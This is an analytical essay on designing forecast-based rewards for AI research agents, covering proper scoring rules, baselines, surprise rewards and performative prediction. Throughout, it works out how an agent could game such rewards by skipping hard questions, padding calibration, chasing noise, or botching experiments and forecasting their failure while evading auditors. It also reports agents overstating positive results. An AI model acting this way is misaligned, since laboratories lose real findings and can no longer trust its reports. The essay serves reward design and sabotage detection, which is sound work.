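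Gneiting and Raftery describe an interval score that penalizes wide ranges. For a range that should contain the result 90% of the time, the penalty is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the result falls outside it. This discourages an agent from widening its range for a given quantity, but not from picking a quantity that hardly varies.

The agent can also repeat an easy prediction. It could forecast the same obvious outcome for a hundred random seeds, or for a hundred similar benchmarks. If the laboratory adds up the rewards, each copy adds 0.98. If it averages them, an agent whose only serious forecast was 50% can raise its average from 0.75 to 0.98 by making 99 easy forecasts.

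Scoring an agent by its average error also rewards skipping hard questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) proves that a forecaster with an average squared error of p(1 − p), where p is below 1/2, should answer only questions whose probability is below p or above 1 − p. Questions between those limits have a higher expected error than the forecaster's current average, even if the forecaster knows their probabilities exactly. If the average squared error is b², a forecast between b and 1 − b will worsen it whatever the outcome.

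The informed forecaster in the earlier example of 100 changes had an average reward of 0.88. If it had not forecast the 20 promising changes, its average would have been 0.91. Using the average as the reward would therefore reward this agent for avoiding the changes most likely to work.

Adding up the rewards avoids this incentive only if the constant in the reward is right. With 1 − (p − y)², every forecast earns something, so more forecasts are always better. With −(p − y)², every uncertain forecast has a negative expected reward, so the agent scores better by not forecasting. *FutureWorld* prevents this by giving −1 for a missing forecast.

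Organisers of human forecasting tournaments have long worried that forecasters will choose easy questions. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* criticises the advice in the book *Superforecasting* to "focus on questions where your hard work is likely to pay off", because people need answers to hard questions too. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) standardises scores within each question because users of the platform it studies could lower their error by choosing easier ones. In *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024), forecasters who came late to a question received the median score for the days they had missed. These precautions don't measure how much gaming took place. Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues (2017), in *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment*, found that good forecasters chose to answer more questions than bad ones, which we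 would not expect if the best scores came mainly from skipping. But people who enter tournaments out of interest have less reason to skip questions than a model trained only to improve its score.

### Why rewarding calibration alone is worse

A reward for calibration is much easier to game, even though calibration doesn't depend on how predictable the events are. The forecaster who gave all 100 changes the base rate of 20% would receive the same full marks as the informed one.

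An agent could also improve its calibration record by making dishonest forecasts. Suppose it gave ten changes a 70% chance of working, and nine worked. If it then gave 70% to three changes it knew would fail, 9 of 13, or 69%, of its 70% forecasts would have come true. This would raise a calibration reward. Under the Brier reward, however, each of those three forecasts would earn 0.51, while an honest forecast of 0% would earn 1.

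In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the events can become calibrated over time. This holds for every sequence of yes-or-no outcomes, even one chosen by an opponent trying to make the forecaster miscalibrated. The forecaster must choose its forecasts partly at random, because an opponent who knows a fixed rule can make the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevent it otherwise.

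In a simplified version of the method, the forecaster keeps a separate record for each whole percentage from 0% to 100%. If any percentage has an accurate record so far, the forecaster uses it again. Otherwise, the events at every percentage have happened either too often or too rarely. Events forecast at 0% can't happen too rarely and events forecast at 100% can't happen too often, so there must be two neighbours, say 30% and 31%, where the 30% events have happened too often and the 31% events too rarely. The forecaster picks one of the two at random, favouring the one with the smaller accumulated error. Whether or not the event happens, the expected harm to one record then almost cancels the expected improvement in the other.

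The proof assumes that the forecaster learns each outcome before making its next forecast, and that the opponent fixes the outcome without seeing which of the two neighbours the forecaster picked. It also needs a long sequence, since the record only approaches calibration over time and may be poor early on. Finally, it assumes that the examiner checks only whether the frequencies match the forecasts. A research agent could easily meet the second condition, because nobody chooses its experiments' results to make its forecasts wrong. A laboratory that rewarded only calibration could therefore end up with an agent that follows this recipe and knows nothing about training language models. Under the Brier reward, with a steady base rate of 20%, the recipe would score about 0.84, the same as always forecasting the base rate.

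### Rewarding improvement on a baseline

The main remedy is to subtract the score of a baseline forecast q, which might come from a base rate, a simple statistical model or another forecaster. The baseline-relative score is

(q − y)² − (p − y)²,

the baseline's squared error minus the agent's. The agent's report has no effect on the first term, so honesty is still the best policy. If the agent's belief p is right, its own expected squared error is p(1 − p) and the baseline's is p(1 − p) + (p − q)². The expected score is the difference, (p − q)². Its stake in the outcome is 2(p − q), so it no longer cares about the result when it agrees with the baseline.

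The reward now comes only from disagreement with the baseline, not from predictability. An agent that knows no more than the baseline can report q and earn exactly zero, so it has no reason to skip a question. The table compares expected rewards for an honest agent.

| Experiment | Agent's forecast | Baseline | Expected Brier reward | Expected baseline-relative score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A coin toss for everyone | 50% | 50% | 0.75 | 0 |
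| A change that the agent has good reason to like | 70% | 20% | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| An obvious result, naive baseline | 98% | 50% | 0.98 | 0.23 |
| An obvious result, good baseline | 98% | 97% | 0.98 | 0.0001 |

The last two rows concern the same experiment. A laboratory that uses 50% as its baseline for every experiment rewards the obvious result nearly as much as real insight into a promising change. Using a base rate from past experiments doesn't fully solve this. If a fifth of all changes work, the agent could take a change that published research has already shown to be effective, present it as a new idea and give it a 98% chance. Its expected score would be 0.61, far more than for a genuine discovery at 70%. The baseline therefore needs access to whatever the agent can read, including the results of its earlier experiments. Otherwise the agent is rewarded for having information the baseline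 lacks, and it has a reason to keep that gap wide.

A strong baseline doesn't weaken the incentive for honesty. If the baseline predicts q and the agent reports r when it believes p, its expected score is (p − q)² − (r − p)², so a misreport lowers the expected score by the same amount whatever the baseline is. But a baseline-relative score does encourage the agent to choose some kinds of question over others. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that have a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly and does no better than the base rate on the others. A second knows nothing about the rare events but cuts the squared error on the 50% questions from 0.25 to 0.15. Relative to the base rates, the first gains 0.024 per question on average and the second gains 0.05.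 Even a perfect prediction about a 5% event gains only 0.0475 in expectation, so an agent rewarded this way would have little reason to investigate unlikely outcomes.

Benchmarks for AI forecasters adjust scores for question difficulty in different ways. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) subtracts the mean squared error of all the systems on each question. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) reports a score that subtracts an estimate of the question's difficulty. The ForecastBench leaderboard used this score as its official measure until March 2026. The two adjustments would create different incentives if a designer used them as rewards. Suppose the reference forecast is 97% and the agent believes and reports 50%. If the designer subtracts the reference's actual squared error, the agent expects to gain 0.22, because it thinks the reference is badly wrong. If the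 designer subtracts the squared error expected if the reference is correct, 0.97 × 0.03, the agent expects to lose 0.22, because the reference forecast implies that the question is easy. The second version would teach an agent to avoid questions on which it has doubts that the reference does not share.

### Why dividing by the baseline's score goes wrong

Forecasters often report a skill score, which divides by the baseline's error instead of subtracting it. For a single question, the score is 1 − (p − y)²/(q − y)². It is easy to interpret, since 0 means no better than the baseline and 1 means perfect. But because the divisor depends on the outcome, the score can be badly improper as a reward, meaning the agent can expect to score higher by reporting a probability it doesn't believe.

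Suppose the baseline is 20% and the agent believes that the change has a 70% chance of working. The baseline's squared error is 0.64 if the change works and 0.04 if it fails, so the skill score magnifies the agent's errors 16 times more after a failure than after a success. The agent's best report, for a belief b, is

bq² / (bq² + (1 − b)(1 − q)²),

which comes to 13% here. An agent that thinks the change will probably work would earn most by announcing that it almost certainly won't. With a baseline of 50%, the two divisors are equal and the problem disappears.

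Dividing a score by a number that is the same for every outcome doesn't change the incentive to forecast honestly. *Evolving with Open Worlds* does this when it divides by 1 − 1/K, the score of a forecast that gives all K options equal probability. For questions with a numerical answer, it reports an interval score as a percentage of the true value. That is reasonable for comparing finished systems, but as a training reward it would favour forecasts that are too low, because errors count for more when the true value is small. Dividing the total error over many questions by the baseline's total is less risky than dividing question by question, because each outcome has little influence on the divisor.

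### Market scoring rules and competition

Hanson, who proposed the market in scientific bets, later applied the baseline idea to a sequence of forecasters in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003). His method, a market scoring rule, lets anyone replace the current forecast. When the outcome is known, each forecaster receives the score of their own forecast minus the score of the one they replaced.

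Suppose the current forecast is the base rate of 20%. A model that has read the literature raises it to 40%, and then the research agent raises it to 70%. If the change works, the literature model earns 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 and the agent earns 0.36 − 0.09 = 0.27. If the change fails, the literature model loses 0.12 and the agent loses 0.33. The total reward is the improvement in score from 20% to 70%, however many forecasters take part. Repeating an experiment also earns little, because the current forecast for the repeat already reflects the first result. However, a forecaster with two turns might mislead the others on the first and earn reward by correcting them on the second.

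Hudson analyses a simultaneous version, in which each forecaster's reward is its own score minus the average score of the others. An easy experiment raises everyone's score equally, so nobody gains by persuading the laboratory to run one. In the earlier example, the agent would have no reason to discourage the 50% change. Hudson proves that, among symmetric rules, only this kind of competition lets a decision-maker always choose the best action while getting honest forecasts for it. The proof assumes all forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a strong assumption for research.

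In Hudson's simulation, the competitive reward prevented the manipulation described above. It also removed the manipulation from models that had already learned it, and worked fastest when the two competitors were slightly different versions of one model. This suggests that a laboratory could use a slightly different version of the agent as its competitor, though the simulation is far simpler than a research programme. A competitive reward would also give agents a reason to withhold findings from one another, which might be a problem for a laboratory running many agents.

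### Choosing the questions and paying for information

Someone other than the agent can choose the questions. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers of a large US government forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 picked questions for which a reasonable answer lay between 10% and 90%. Within that range, a well-informed forecaster's expected Brier reward varies only between 0.75 and 0.91. *FutureWorld* automates the selection. It collects about 2,000 questions a day from public websites, removes those that are unimportant or have no clear answer, and keeps 500 after balancing the subjects and dropping similar questions. The drawback for a research agent is that deciding what to test is a large part of the work the laboratory wants it to do.

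A laboratory that wants the agent to keep choosing its own experiments could add a bonus for uncertain ones. A bonus of p(1 − p) exactly cancels the advantage of predictability, but if p is the agent's own forecast, the bonus also rewards the agent for misreporting its belief. An agent that believes the probability is b then scores best by reporting (1 + 2b)/4, so it says 60% when it believes 70% and 74% when it believes 98%. The bonus therefore has to be based on someone else's uncertainty about the result.

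A better target is how much an experiment improves predictions about something else. Suppose the laboratory wants to know whether a change will work on its largest model, and the agent tests it on a small one. A separate forecaster gives the change a 20% chance of working at large scale before the small test and 60% after seeing the result. If the change then works at large scale, the forecaster's squared error has fallen from 0.64 to 0.16, and the agent earns the difference, 0.48. A trivial experiment doesn't change the forecast and earns nothing. An experiment that misleads the forecaster earns a negative reward. The drawback is that the laboratory can't calculate the reward until it has run the large experiment, and it will never run most such experiments.

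Economists and computer scientists have also designed proper scoring rules that give forecasters more reason to gather information when doing so takes effort. In *Optimization of Scoring Rules*, Li, Hartline and colleagues (2022) look for the rule that most increases a forecaster's expected reward from making an effort before reporting, when all rewards must lie within a fixed range. Suppose an agent believes a change has a 20% chance of working, and a day of reading would move that belief to 60% with probability 0.2 and to 10% with probability 0.8. Under the Brier reward, the reading raises its expected reward from 0.84 to 0.88. Under the best rule with rewards between 0 and 1, the agent reports only whether the chance is above or below 20%. It gets 1 for a correct "above", 0.25 for a correct "below" and 0 for a mistake. The reading then raises its expected reward from 0.20 to 0.30, so the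 agent would be willing to put in up to two and a half times as much effort.

Such a rule only rewards the agent for working out whether the probability is above or below 20%, so the agent has no reason to distinguish 30% from 95%. *Binary Scoring Rules that Incentivize Precision* (Neyman, Noarov and Weinberg, 2021) studies a forecaster who can keep paying for more evidence, and finds the rule that makes its final forecast as precise as possible. Both designs assume that the forecaster doesn't choose the question. Under the rule with the 20% threshold, an agent that chose its own experiments would pick one that is sure to succeed and score 1.

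### Rewarding surprise instead

Some designers have instead rewarded results that the agent did not expect. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that explores a dataset by proposing and testing hypotheses. The system repeatedly asks a language model whether a hypothesis is true, first without the test result and then with it, and turns each set of answers into a probability distribution. The distance between the two distributions is called Bayesian surprise. The system treats a finding as a success if the result moves the model's average belief across 50%, and it searches for more hypotheses near its successes.

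With 500 hypotheses for each of 21 datasets, this search found 5–29% more surprising results than other search methods. People with graduate training in science or engineering were also surprised by 67% of the findings, compared with 11–21% when the reward was the language model's own rating of how surprising, interesting or useful a hypothesis was. Most of the surprises were hypotheses that the model had rated as likely to be true but the data did not support, so rewarding surprise can make negative results valuable, as rewarding accurate forecasts can.

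AutoDiscovery uses surprise to guide a search and does not use it to train the model. An agent trained to maximize its own surprise would have a reason to misreport its expectations. If the reward were (p − y)², where p is the reported probability and y is 1 if the predicted result occurs and 0 otherwise, an agent that believed the probability was 70% would report 0%. Its expected reward would be 0.7, compared with 0.21 for reporting 70%. The prior belief would therefore have to come from a source other than the agent.

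The larger weakness is that an agent rewarded for its prediction errors is drawn to noise. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed this reward in 1991, and *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts that the flaw soon appeared. The agent will keep watching a television that shows random images, because it can never learn to predict the next one. *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) put such a television in a simulated maze. The television slowed learning drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal when run for long enough. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) classifies the behaviour as reward hacking, since the prediction error stays high while the agent gains no useful information.

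An agent rewarded for surprise would do better to run each experiment on a noisy benchmark only once. A useless change that shows a gain of at least one point in about a quarter of single runs would do so only about once in 2,300 attempts if the agent averaged 25 runs. AutoDiscovery's definition of surprise does not distinguish a fluke from a discovery. Human reviewers judged about 98% of a sample of its experiments and code to be valid, but a valid analysis can still produce a fluke, particularly when the system runs 500 experiments on one dataset.

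Current agents already tend to play up good results without any reward for surprise. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which describes four attempts at autonomous research, found that the agents' write-ups emphasized positive indicators even when the results contained clear failures. The paper's explanation, that this comes from training on human approval, is a guess. Whatever the cause, a reward for surprise would probably not make such agents more cautious.

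The usual fix, which also goes back to Schmidhuber, is to reward a fall in prediction error instead of the error itself. Random images never become more predictable, so the agent stops earning reward for watching the television. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) makes a similar case for rewarding the change in the agent's beliefs, which is small both where everything is predictable and where nothing can be learned. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tests a reward for improvement in a grid of 900 cells, half of which show a new random pattern on every visit, and measures only how well the agent learns the other half. For a research agent, the equivalent would be to have it forecast the result of a replication before and after the original run, and reward the improvement. The laboratory would still have to score the earlier forecast or take it from a baseline, because the agent could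 otherwise show improvement by starting with a bad guess.

Near-duplicates are also a problem for measuring surprise, because a result can count as surprising even when similar earlier results made it predictable. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* that AutoDiscovery always measured surprise against the model's original beliefs, even after hundreds of experiments. When the model saw the most similar earlier findings before stating its belief, about 37% of the surprises disappeared. Experts in neuroscience and social science reviewed smaller samples and said that earlier findings would have informed their expectations for 30% and 25% of the surprising hypotheses, respectively. A baseline that is never updated with the agent's previous results would reward the agent too much in the same way.

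Correcting the measure of surprise used as the reward barely changed the number of findings that were surprising in light of earlier ones. The number rose by 31% only when the researchers also changed how the system picked its next hypothesis, so that it discarded hypotheses that earlier results already bore on and preferred those least like anything it had tested. A reward has less influence when it guides a search than when it trains the model, so an agent in training might respond more to the correction. But the result is a reason to check an agent's choice of experiments directly, even after improving the scoring formula.

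## Can the agent make its own predictions come true?

A proper scoring rule guarantees honesty only if the forecaster has no influence over the event, and a research agent has a lot. Its forecast may change what other people do, which may in turn change the result. The agent also writes the code, launches the runs and often reports the scores, so it can bring about the result it predicted even if nobody else sees the forecast. Most of the relevant theory concerns the effect of forecasts on other people, and much of it no longer holds when the forecaster runs the experiment.

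### Influence through other people

In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative" for predictions that change the probability of an event when they are announced. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so a higher forecast makes a run more likely. In their example, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate if published. Under the Brier reward, the AI's expected reward would be 0.91 for forecasting either 10% or 90%, and 0.76 for forecasting 60%. The AI would therefore have a reason to avoid the 60% forecast, but no reason to prefer 10% to 90%, even though a run is much more likely after the 90% forecast.

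A forecast can also make itself wrong. Boeken and colleagues describe a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents the rise. If policymakers act whenever the forecast exceeds 50%, and their action always works, no forecast can be accurate.

Something similar could happen in a laboratory. If the agent gives its change to the training recipe a 70% chance of working, the head of the laboratory might assign more computing time to tuning it. If the agent says 10%, the change might get only whatever time is left over. Either way, acting on the forecast makes it more accurate.

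### What an agent gains by forcing the result

In the running example, an honest 70% forecast has an expected Brier reward of 0.79. If the agent can make sure that the change appears to work, it earns 0.91 for the same forecast.

An agent that plans ahead can do better, because it can choose its forecast and its sabotage together. If it believes that a competent test has a 50% chance of success, forecasting 50% and running the test competently earns an expected reward of 0.75. If it instead forecasts 2% and then lets the run fail, perhaps by choosing a learning rate that doesn't suit the new recipe, its reward is 1 − 0.02² = 0.9996. The forecast is honest, because an agent that intends to fail expects failure. A laboratory that checked a hundred such forecasts would find the agent's calibration excellent.

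An agent that can force a result gains up to p(1 − p) over an honest agent that gives that result probability p. This amount is the uncertainty term in Murphy's breakdown of the Brier reward, a term forecasters can't change when they don't control the events. The gain is largest at p = 50%, so the incentive to force a result is strongest for the experiments that are hardest to predict, which are often the ones most worth running.

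An agent can make an experiment fail much more easily than it can make one succeed. One plausible mistake is enough to make a good change fail, and such mistakes are common in research code anyway, whereas making a useless change work requires finding a real improvement or faking one. In the earlier example of 100 changes of which 20 work, the informed forecaster has an average reward of 0.88. If the agent botched all 100 and forecast a 2% chance of success each time, its average would be 0.9996, and the laboratory would miss all 20 improvements.

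Subtracting a baseline forecast's score doesn't solve this if the baseline is 50%. The baseline's squared error is 0.25 whatever happens, so the saboteur earns 0.25 − 0.0004 = 0.2496, while an honest agent that forecasts 50% earns nothing on average. The table compares four rewards for an agent that believes a competent test has a 50% chance of success.

| Reward | Competent test, 50% forecast (expected) | Deliberate failure, 2% forecast | Faked success, 98% forecast |
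|---|---|---|---|
| Brier reward | 0.75 | 0.9996 | 0.9996 |
| Brier reward relative to a 50% baseline | 0 | 0.2496 | 0.2496 |
| Brier reward relative to a 20% baseline | 0.09 | 0.0396 | 0.6396 |
| Brier reward plus 1 if the change works | 1.25 | 0.9996 | 1.9996 |

A baseline of 20%, the base rate in the example, gives some protection against sabotage because failure is now the expected result. With that baseline, a competent test earns more than deliberate failure only if the agent gives the change more than a 40% chance of working. The informed forecaster would therefore do best to test its 20 promising changes properly and botch the other 80, and the laboratory would lose 8 working changes. The 20% baseline also makes faked success earn far more, because success is now surprising.

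Ordinary training could find this strategy even if the agent never intended sabotage. If the agent makes the forecast and runs the experiment in the same attempt, reinforcement learning credits both for the score. Attempts in which the agent happened to write careless code and predict that it would fail would earn close to 1, while careful attempts at uncertain experiments would earn about 0.75. Training could gradually teach the agent to write careless code and correctly predict its failure. This is an inference from how reinforcement learning works, and the size of the effect would depend on how often such careless, pessimistic attempts occur by chance.

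The laboratory could discourage sabotage by inspecting failed runs and cancelling the reward for any failure it recognises as deliberate. An agent that thinks its experiment has a 50% chance of success would then gain from sabotage only if auditors caught it less than about 25% of the time. For an agent that thinks the chance is 90%, the threshold is about 9%. Auditors could easily reach these detection rates if they could tell deliberate mistakes from honest ones, but that is hard when the agent's code is long and the mistake is an ordinary one.

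### Rules that reward honesty despite some influence

Researchers studying performative prediction have looked for scoring rules that tolerate limited influence. For the model described earlier, in which a forecast pulls the true probability towards itself, Chan derives the announcement that maximises a quadratic score such as the Brier reward. Suppose a change would have a 70% chance of working if the agent said nothing, and a forecast pulls that chance a quarter of the way towards itself. The agent then does best to announce 80%, which raises the true chance to 72.5% and leaves the announcement 7.5 percentage points too high. If the forecast pulls the chance at least three eighths of the way, the best announcement is 100%.

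Chan also models a case in which extreme forecasts push the probability towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate looks certain to win. The forecaster's best announcements are then too cautious. In both models, an auditor who fines misreports can shrink the error, but only an infinite fine would remove it. With an expected fine of twice the squared misreport, the best announcement in the example above falls from 80% to 72%.

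If an agent runs the experiment and can force either result, its forecast has the strongest possible pull. The probability becomes whatever the agent announces, so it does best to announce 0% or 100%. Chan's audit doesn't carry over well either, because it compares the forecast with the probability that existed before the announcement. To do that for a botched experiment, the laboratory would have to know how likely the change was to work if done competently, which the experiment was supposed to help it find out.

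Oesterheld and colleagues make the looser assumption that moving the forecast by one point can't move the true probability by more than some fixed number of points. For the Brier reward, the resulting error is the strength of the influence times the announcement's distance from 50%, which gives 0.25 × 30 = 7.5 points in the example. They prove that for yes-or-no events a designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing one of the proper rules described earlier, in which the stake in the outcome grows exponentially with the forecast.

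With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can do this. Some error always remains, and when the influence is weak, the error is at least proportional to it. A laboratory would face this limit if it asked for the probabilities of a gain, a loss and no change. Oesterheld and colleagues simulated 948 random situations with five outcomes and a quadratic rule. On average, the best announcement was 0.10 from the true probabilities, on a scale where two forecasts that are each certain of a different outcome are 1.41 apart. The influence in these simulations was random, so the average is weak evidence about any real laboratory.

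Their result for yes-or-no events partly holds when the forecaster runs the experiment, though for a different reason. An agent with full control can make any forecast accurate, so it chooses the accurate forecast with the highest reward. The exponential rule has a positive stake at every forecast, so the agent prefers the highest forecast it can make accurate. If it can botch an experiment but can't fake a success, it earns most by trying its best and forecasting the resulting chance of success. Under the Brier reward, the same agent earns most by forecasting 0% and failing. The exponential rule protects the laboratory only if the agent forecasts success. If it forecast the probability of failure under the same rule, it would earn most by failing.

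An older proposal prevents forecasts from influencing results through their readers by rewarding only unread forecasts. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017) suggested it for AI oracles, which answer questions but don't act on the world. The laboratory could seal a random tenth of the agent's forecasts until it has settled the results, and reward only those. Nobody can react to a sealed forecast, and since the agent doesn't know in advance which forecasts will be sealed, it has no reason to shade the others. However, nine in ten experiments would produce no reward, and the forecasts that people do read would describe what would have happened if nobody had read them. In Chan's example, the agent would forecast 70%, and reading this would leave the chance unchanged only because the forecast pulls the probability towards 70%, where it already is.

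Sealing the forecast doesn't help when the same agent runs the experiment, because the agent remembers what it predicted. The laboratory could give the experiment to a fresh copy of the model that hasn't seen the forecast, but that already separates forecasting from running the experiment.

### Forecasts that guide decisions

A laboratory asks for forecasts mainly to decide what to do next, so the agent can also influence results through its forecasts. In the earlier example, an agent understated the chances of a 50% change so that the laboratory would test a more predictable 25% one. Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that this problem is general. As Hudson explains their theorem, if a decision-maker always takes the action that looks best according to the forecasts, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee an honest forecast for that action.

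Asking for conditional forecasts partly solves this problem. Boeken and colleagues would have the forecaster estimate how likely a rise in cases is if policymakers impose distancing and if they don't. Both estimates can be accurate whatever the policymakers do. In a laboratory, the agent could give one probability for 10 hours of computing time and another for 100 hours, and the head of the laboratory could then choose the budget without making either forecast wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that such forecasts are guaranteed to have a correct answer only if the condition captures every way the forecast affects the result.

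That requirement fails for an agent that runs the experiment, because the budget doesn't capture the quality of the code. The laboratory could ask for the probability of success given the exact program and settings, both frozen before the forecast. The forecast would then have a well-defined correct answer, but an agent could still write a poor program and accurately forecast its failure.

Even when a correct conditional forecast exists, ordinary scoring rules don't guarantee that the agent will report it, because the agent can still gain by steering the decision towards a more predictable option. Boeken and colleagues discuss several fixes, which differ in how well they work if the forecaster also runs the experiment.

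One fix, proposed earlier by Chen and colleagues, is to choose partly at random which changes to test. If the laboratory gives every proposed change some chance of being tested and divides each tested change's score by that chance, the expected total is the sum of the scores all the changes would get if tested. This total doesn't depend on which changes the laboratory prefers, so the agent gains nothing by steering the choice. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a bad action at random. This matters less when the bad action is an inexpensive training run than when it is a medical treatment. But random choice doesn't stop the agent from botching a test after the laboratory has picked it.

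Another fix is to reward the agent with the value of the result to the decision-maker, plus a proper score too small for the agent to gain by steering the decision-maker to a worse option. If the laboratory knows that any two changes differ in their chance of success by more than 5 percentage points, it could give a reward of 1 for success plus 0.05 times the Brier reward. Success then always earns at least 0.95 more than failure, which removes the incentive for sabotage. But almost all of the reward now depends on good results, so the agent again has an incentive to fake them.

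The most interesting fix tries to reward accuracy without rewarding predictability. The laboratory runs the experiment at least twice and squares the gap between the forecast and the observed success rate. The penalty is this squared gap minus an estimate of what chance alone would produce. With a 70% forecast and two runs, the penalty is 0.09 if both succeed, 0.49 if both fail, and −0.21, which is a bonus, if they disagree. If each run independently has a 70% chance of success, the penalty averages 0. It also averages 0 for an accurate 2% forecast, so an agent that sabotages its experiment to make failure predictable earns no more on average than one that makes an honest attempt and forecasts it accurately.

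The calculation assumes that the runs are independent draws, but repeated tests of one change usually aren't. The agent is uncertain partly because of random seeds and partly because it doesn't know whether the change works at all. Suppose the change succeeds in every run or in none, and the agent gives it a 70% chance. The two runs always give the same result, so the average penalty is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, the same as under the Brier reward. The agent can still reduce the penalty to 0 by forecasting 0% and botching both runs. The repair therefore removes the incentive to avoid noise, but not the incentive to avoid questions whose answers nobody knows yet.

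Hudson's competitive reward gives forecasters only the amount by which they beat one another. The proof behind it assumes that they all know the true probabilities. But if one of them runs the experiment, the true probability depends on whether that forecaster intends to run it properly, which only it knows. Suppose it forecasts a 2% chance of success and fails on purpose, while its competitor expects a competent test and forecasts 50%. The saboteur earns 0.2496, the same as it would against a fixed baseline of 50%.

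The sabotage would continue even if the competitor learned to expect it. If the competitor always predicted failure, the agent could beat its predictions by doing some experiments properly. An agent that gives every competent test a 50% chance of success and can't fake a success ends up botching half of its experiments at random, while the competitor always predicts a 25% chance of success. The agent then expects a reward of 0.0625 from each experiment, whether it botches it or not. Competition reduces the gain from sabotage in this example, but the laboratory still loses half of its working changes.

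### Rules written for forecasters who can act

The theories above mostly assume a forecaster who can't affect the outcome. Shi and colleagues consider people who can affect the events they forecast, such as a trader in a market on terrorist attacks. Their requirement, described earlier, is that the forecaster never earns more when the event the payer wants fails to happen than when it happens.

The Brier reward plus 1 for success meets this requirement, as the last row of the table shows. An honest agent that believes b and does its best expects 1 + b², while an agent that fails on purpose can earn at most 1. Unlike most of the results above, this one holds fully when the forecaster runs the experiment, because it was designed for that situation. The reward doesn't stop the agent from faking success, which earns nearly 2. No proper rule can remove both incentives to cheat, because under a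 strictly proper rule the agent is indifferent to the result for at most one forecast. A laboratory that uses forecast scores therefore has to decide which kind of cheating it can police better. Faked success is a reasonable choice, since an auditor can test a specific claim of success and the laboratory has an interest in testing it before building on it.

*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) studies a human worker in a position like the research agent's. The worker has private information about how long a task will take and also decides how hard to work. A manager combines the worker's information with their own to forecast the completion time. The company wants an accurate forecast and the worker's best effort, and it doesn't want the worker and manager to gain by colluding.

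Some plausible scores fail the last test. Suppose the worker's score is twice the manager's forecast, minus the actual time, and the manager's score is a constant minus the squared error of the forecast. If a task takes ten days at full effort and the manager forecasts ten, the worker scores 10 and the manager gets full marks. If the manager forecasts twenty and the worker deliberately takes twenty days, the worker scores 20 and the manager still gets full marks.

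Bacon and colleagues prove which scores avoid this. Both the worker's score and the manager's must be proper for forecasts of an average, the worker's must never rise when the task takes longer, and neither must their total. Suppose no task can take more than 30 days. With x for the actual time and f for the forecast, one score that works for both people is

−60x + 2xf − f².

The part of the score that depends on the forecast f is highest when f equals the expected time. If the forecast is ten days, each extra day of work lowers the score by 40 points, while a forecast that is one day off lowers it by only 1 point on average. At least for short tasks, the score can discourage delay only by making the result matter far more than the forecast. If the laboratory adds a bonus for success to prevent sabotage, the result also matters far more than the forecast in a research agent's reward.

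The proof also relies on two assumptions about workers that a laboratory couldn't take for granted with an agent. The first is that the worker has no reason of its own to slack. The second is that the worker can pretend a finished task is unfinished, but not the reverse. For a research agent, the second assumption means that it can spoil a good result but can't fake one, which holds only if someone else measures the result.

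### Has anyone seen this happen?

The works discussed here are mainly proofs and simulations, and none of them tests a research agent. Hudson's simulation comes closest to an observed case. Its small models learned to steer a decision-maker towards predictable actions, but they had no experiment to run.

Concern about manipulation has affected at least one real forecasting project. The press caricatured the Policy Analysis Market, proposed by the US defence research agency DARPA, as "terrorism futures", and the project failed. The market never opened, so the fear about what traders might do was never tested.

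The agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied were not rewarded for forecasts, and nothing suggests that they spoiled their experiments. But some collaborators complained that the agents had settled too early. An agent can reach a negative result by not trying very hard, and a human reader may struggle to tell this apart from a careful negative result. A forecast reward would be highest for this behaviour if the agent also predicted the negative result.

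A laboratory could test this directly and fairly cheaply by training two copies of an agent on the same experiments, one with a flat reward and one with the Brier reward, and including some changes already known to work. If the Brier-rewarded copy's success rate on those changes fell while its forecasts for them became lower and more accurate, that would be good evidence of sabotage or growing carelessness.

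### Taking the experiment away from the forecaster

The structural solution is to separate forecasting from running the experiment. One agent proposes a change and forecasts the result, another system runs the test, and a third party measures the score. The forecaster still has a stake in the result, but if it can't affect the test, honest reporting is again its best policy under any proper scoring rule, and many of the difficulties above disappear.

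This arrangement loses information. In Bacon and colleagues' model, the company wants to hear from the worker because the worker knows things about the task that the manager doesn't. Similarly, an agent that has written a program and watched its first hundred training steps may have a much better idea of whether the run will succeed than the agent that proposed the change. But it also has the most power to ruin the run, so the laboratory can't get the best-informed forecast without accepting some of that risk.

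Separation can also leave the proposer able to manipulate the design. If the proposer specifies the settings for the test, it can choose bad ones and forecast failure, and the other system will run an experiment that was always going to fail. If the proposer doesn't specify the settings, someone else has to do a good part of the research. Experiments also go wrong partway through, for example when a run crashes or a dataset turns out to contain duplicates, and someone has to decide on a repair. If the proposer makes the repair, it can again influence the result after making its forecast.

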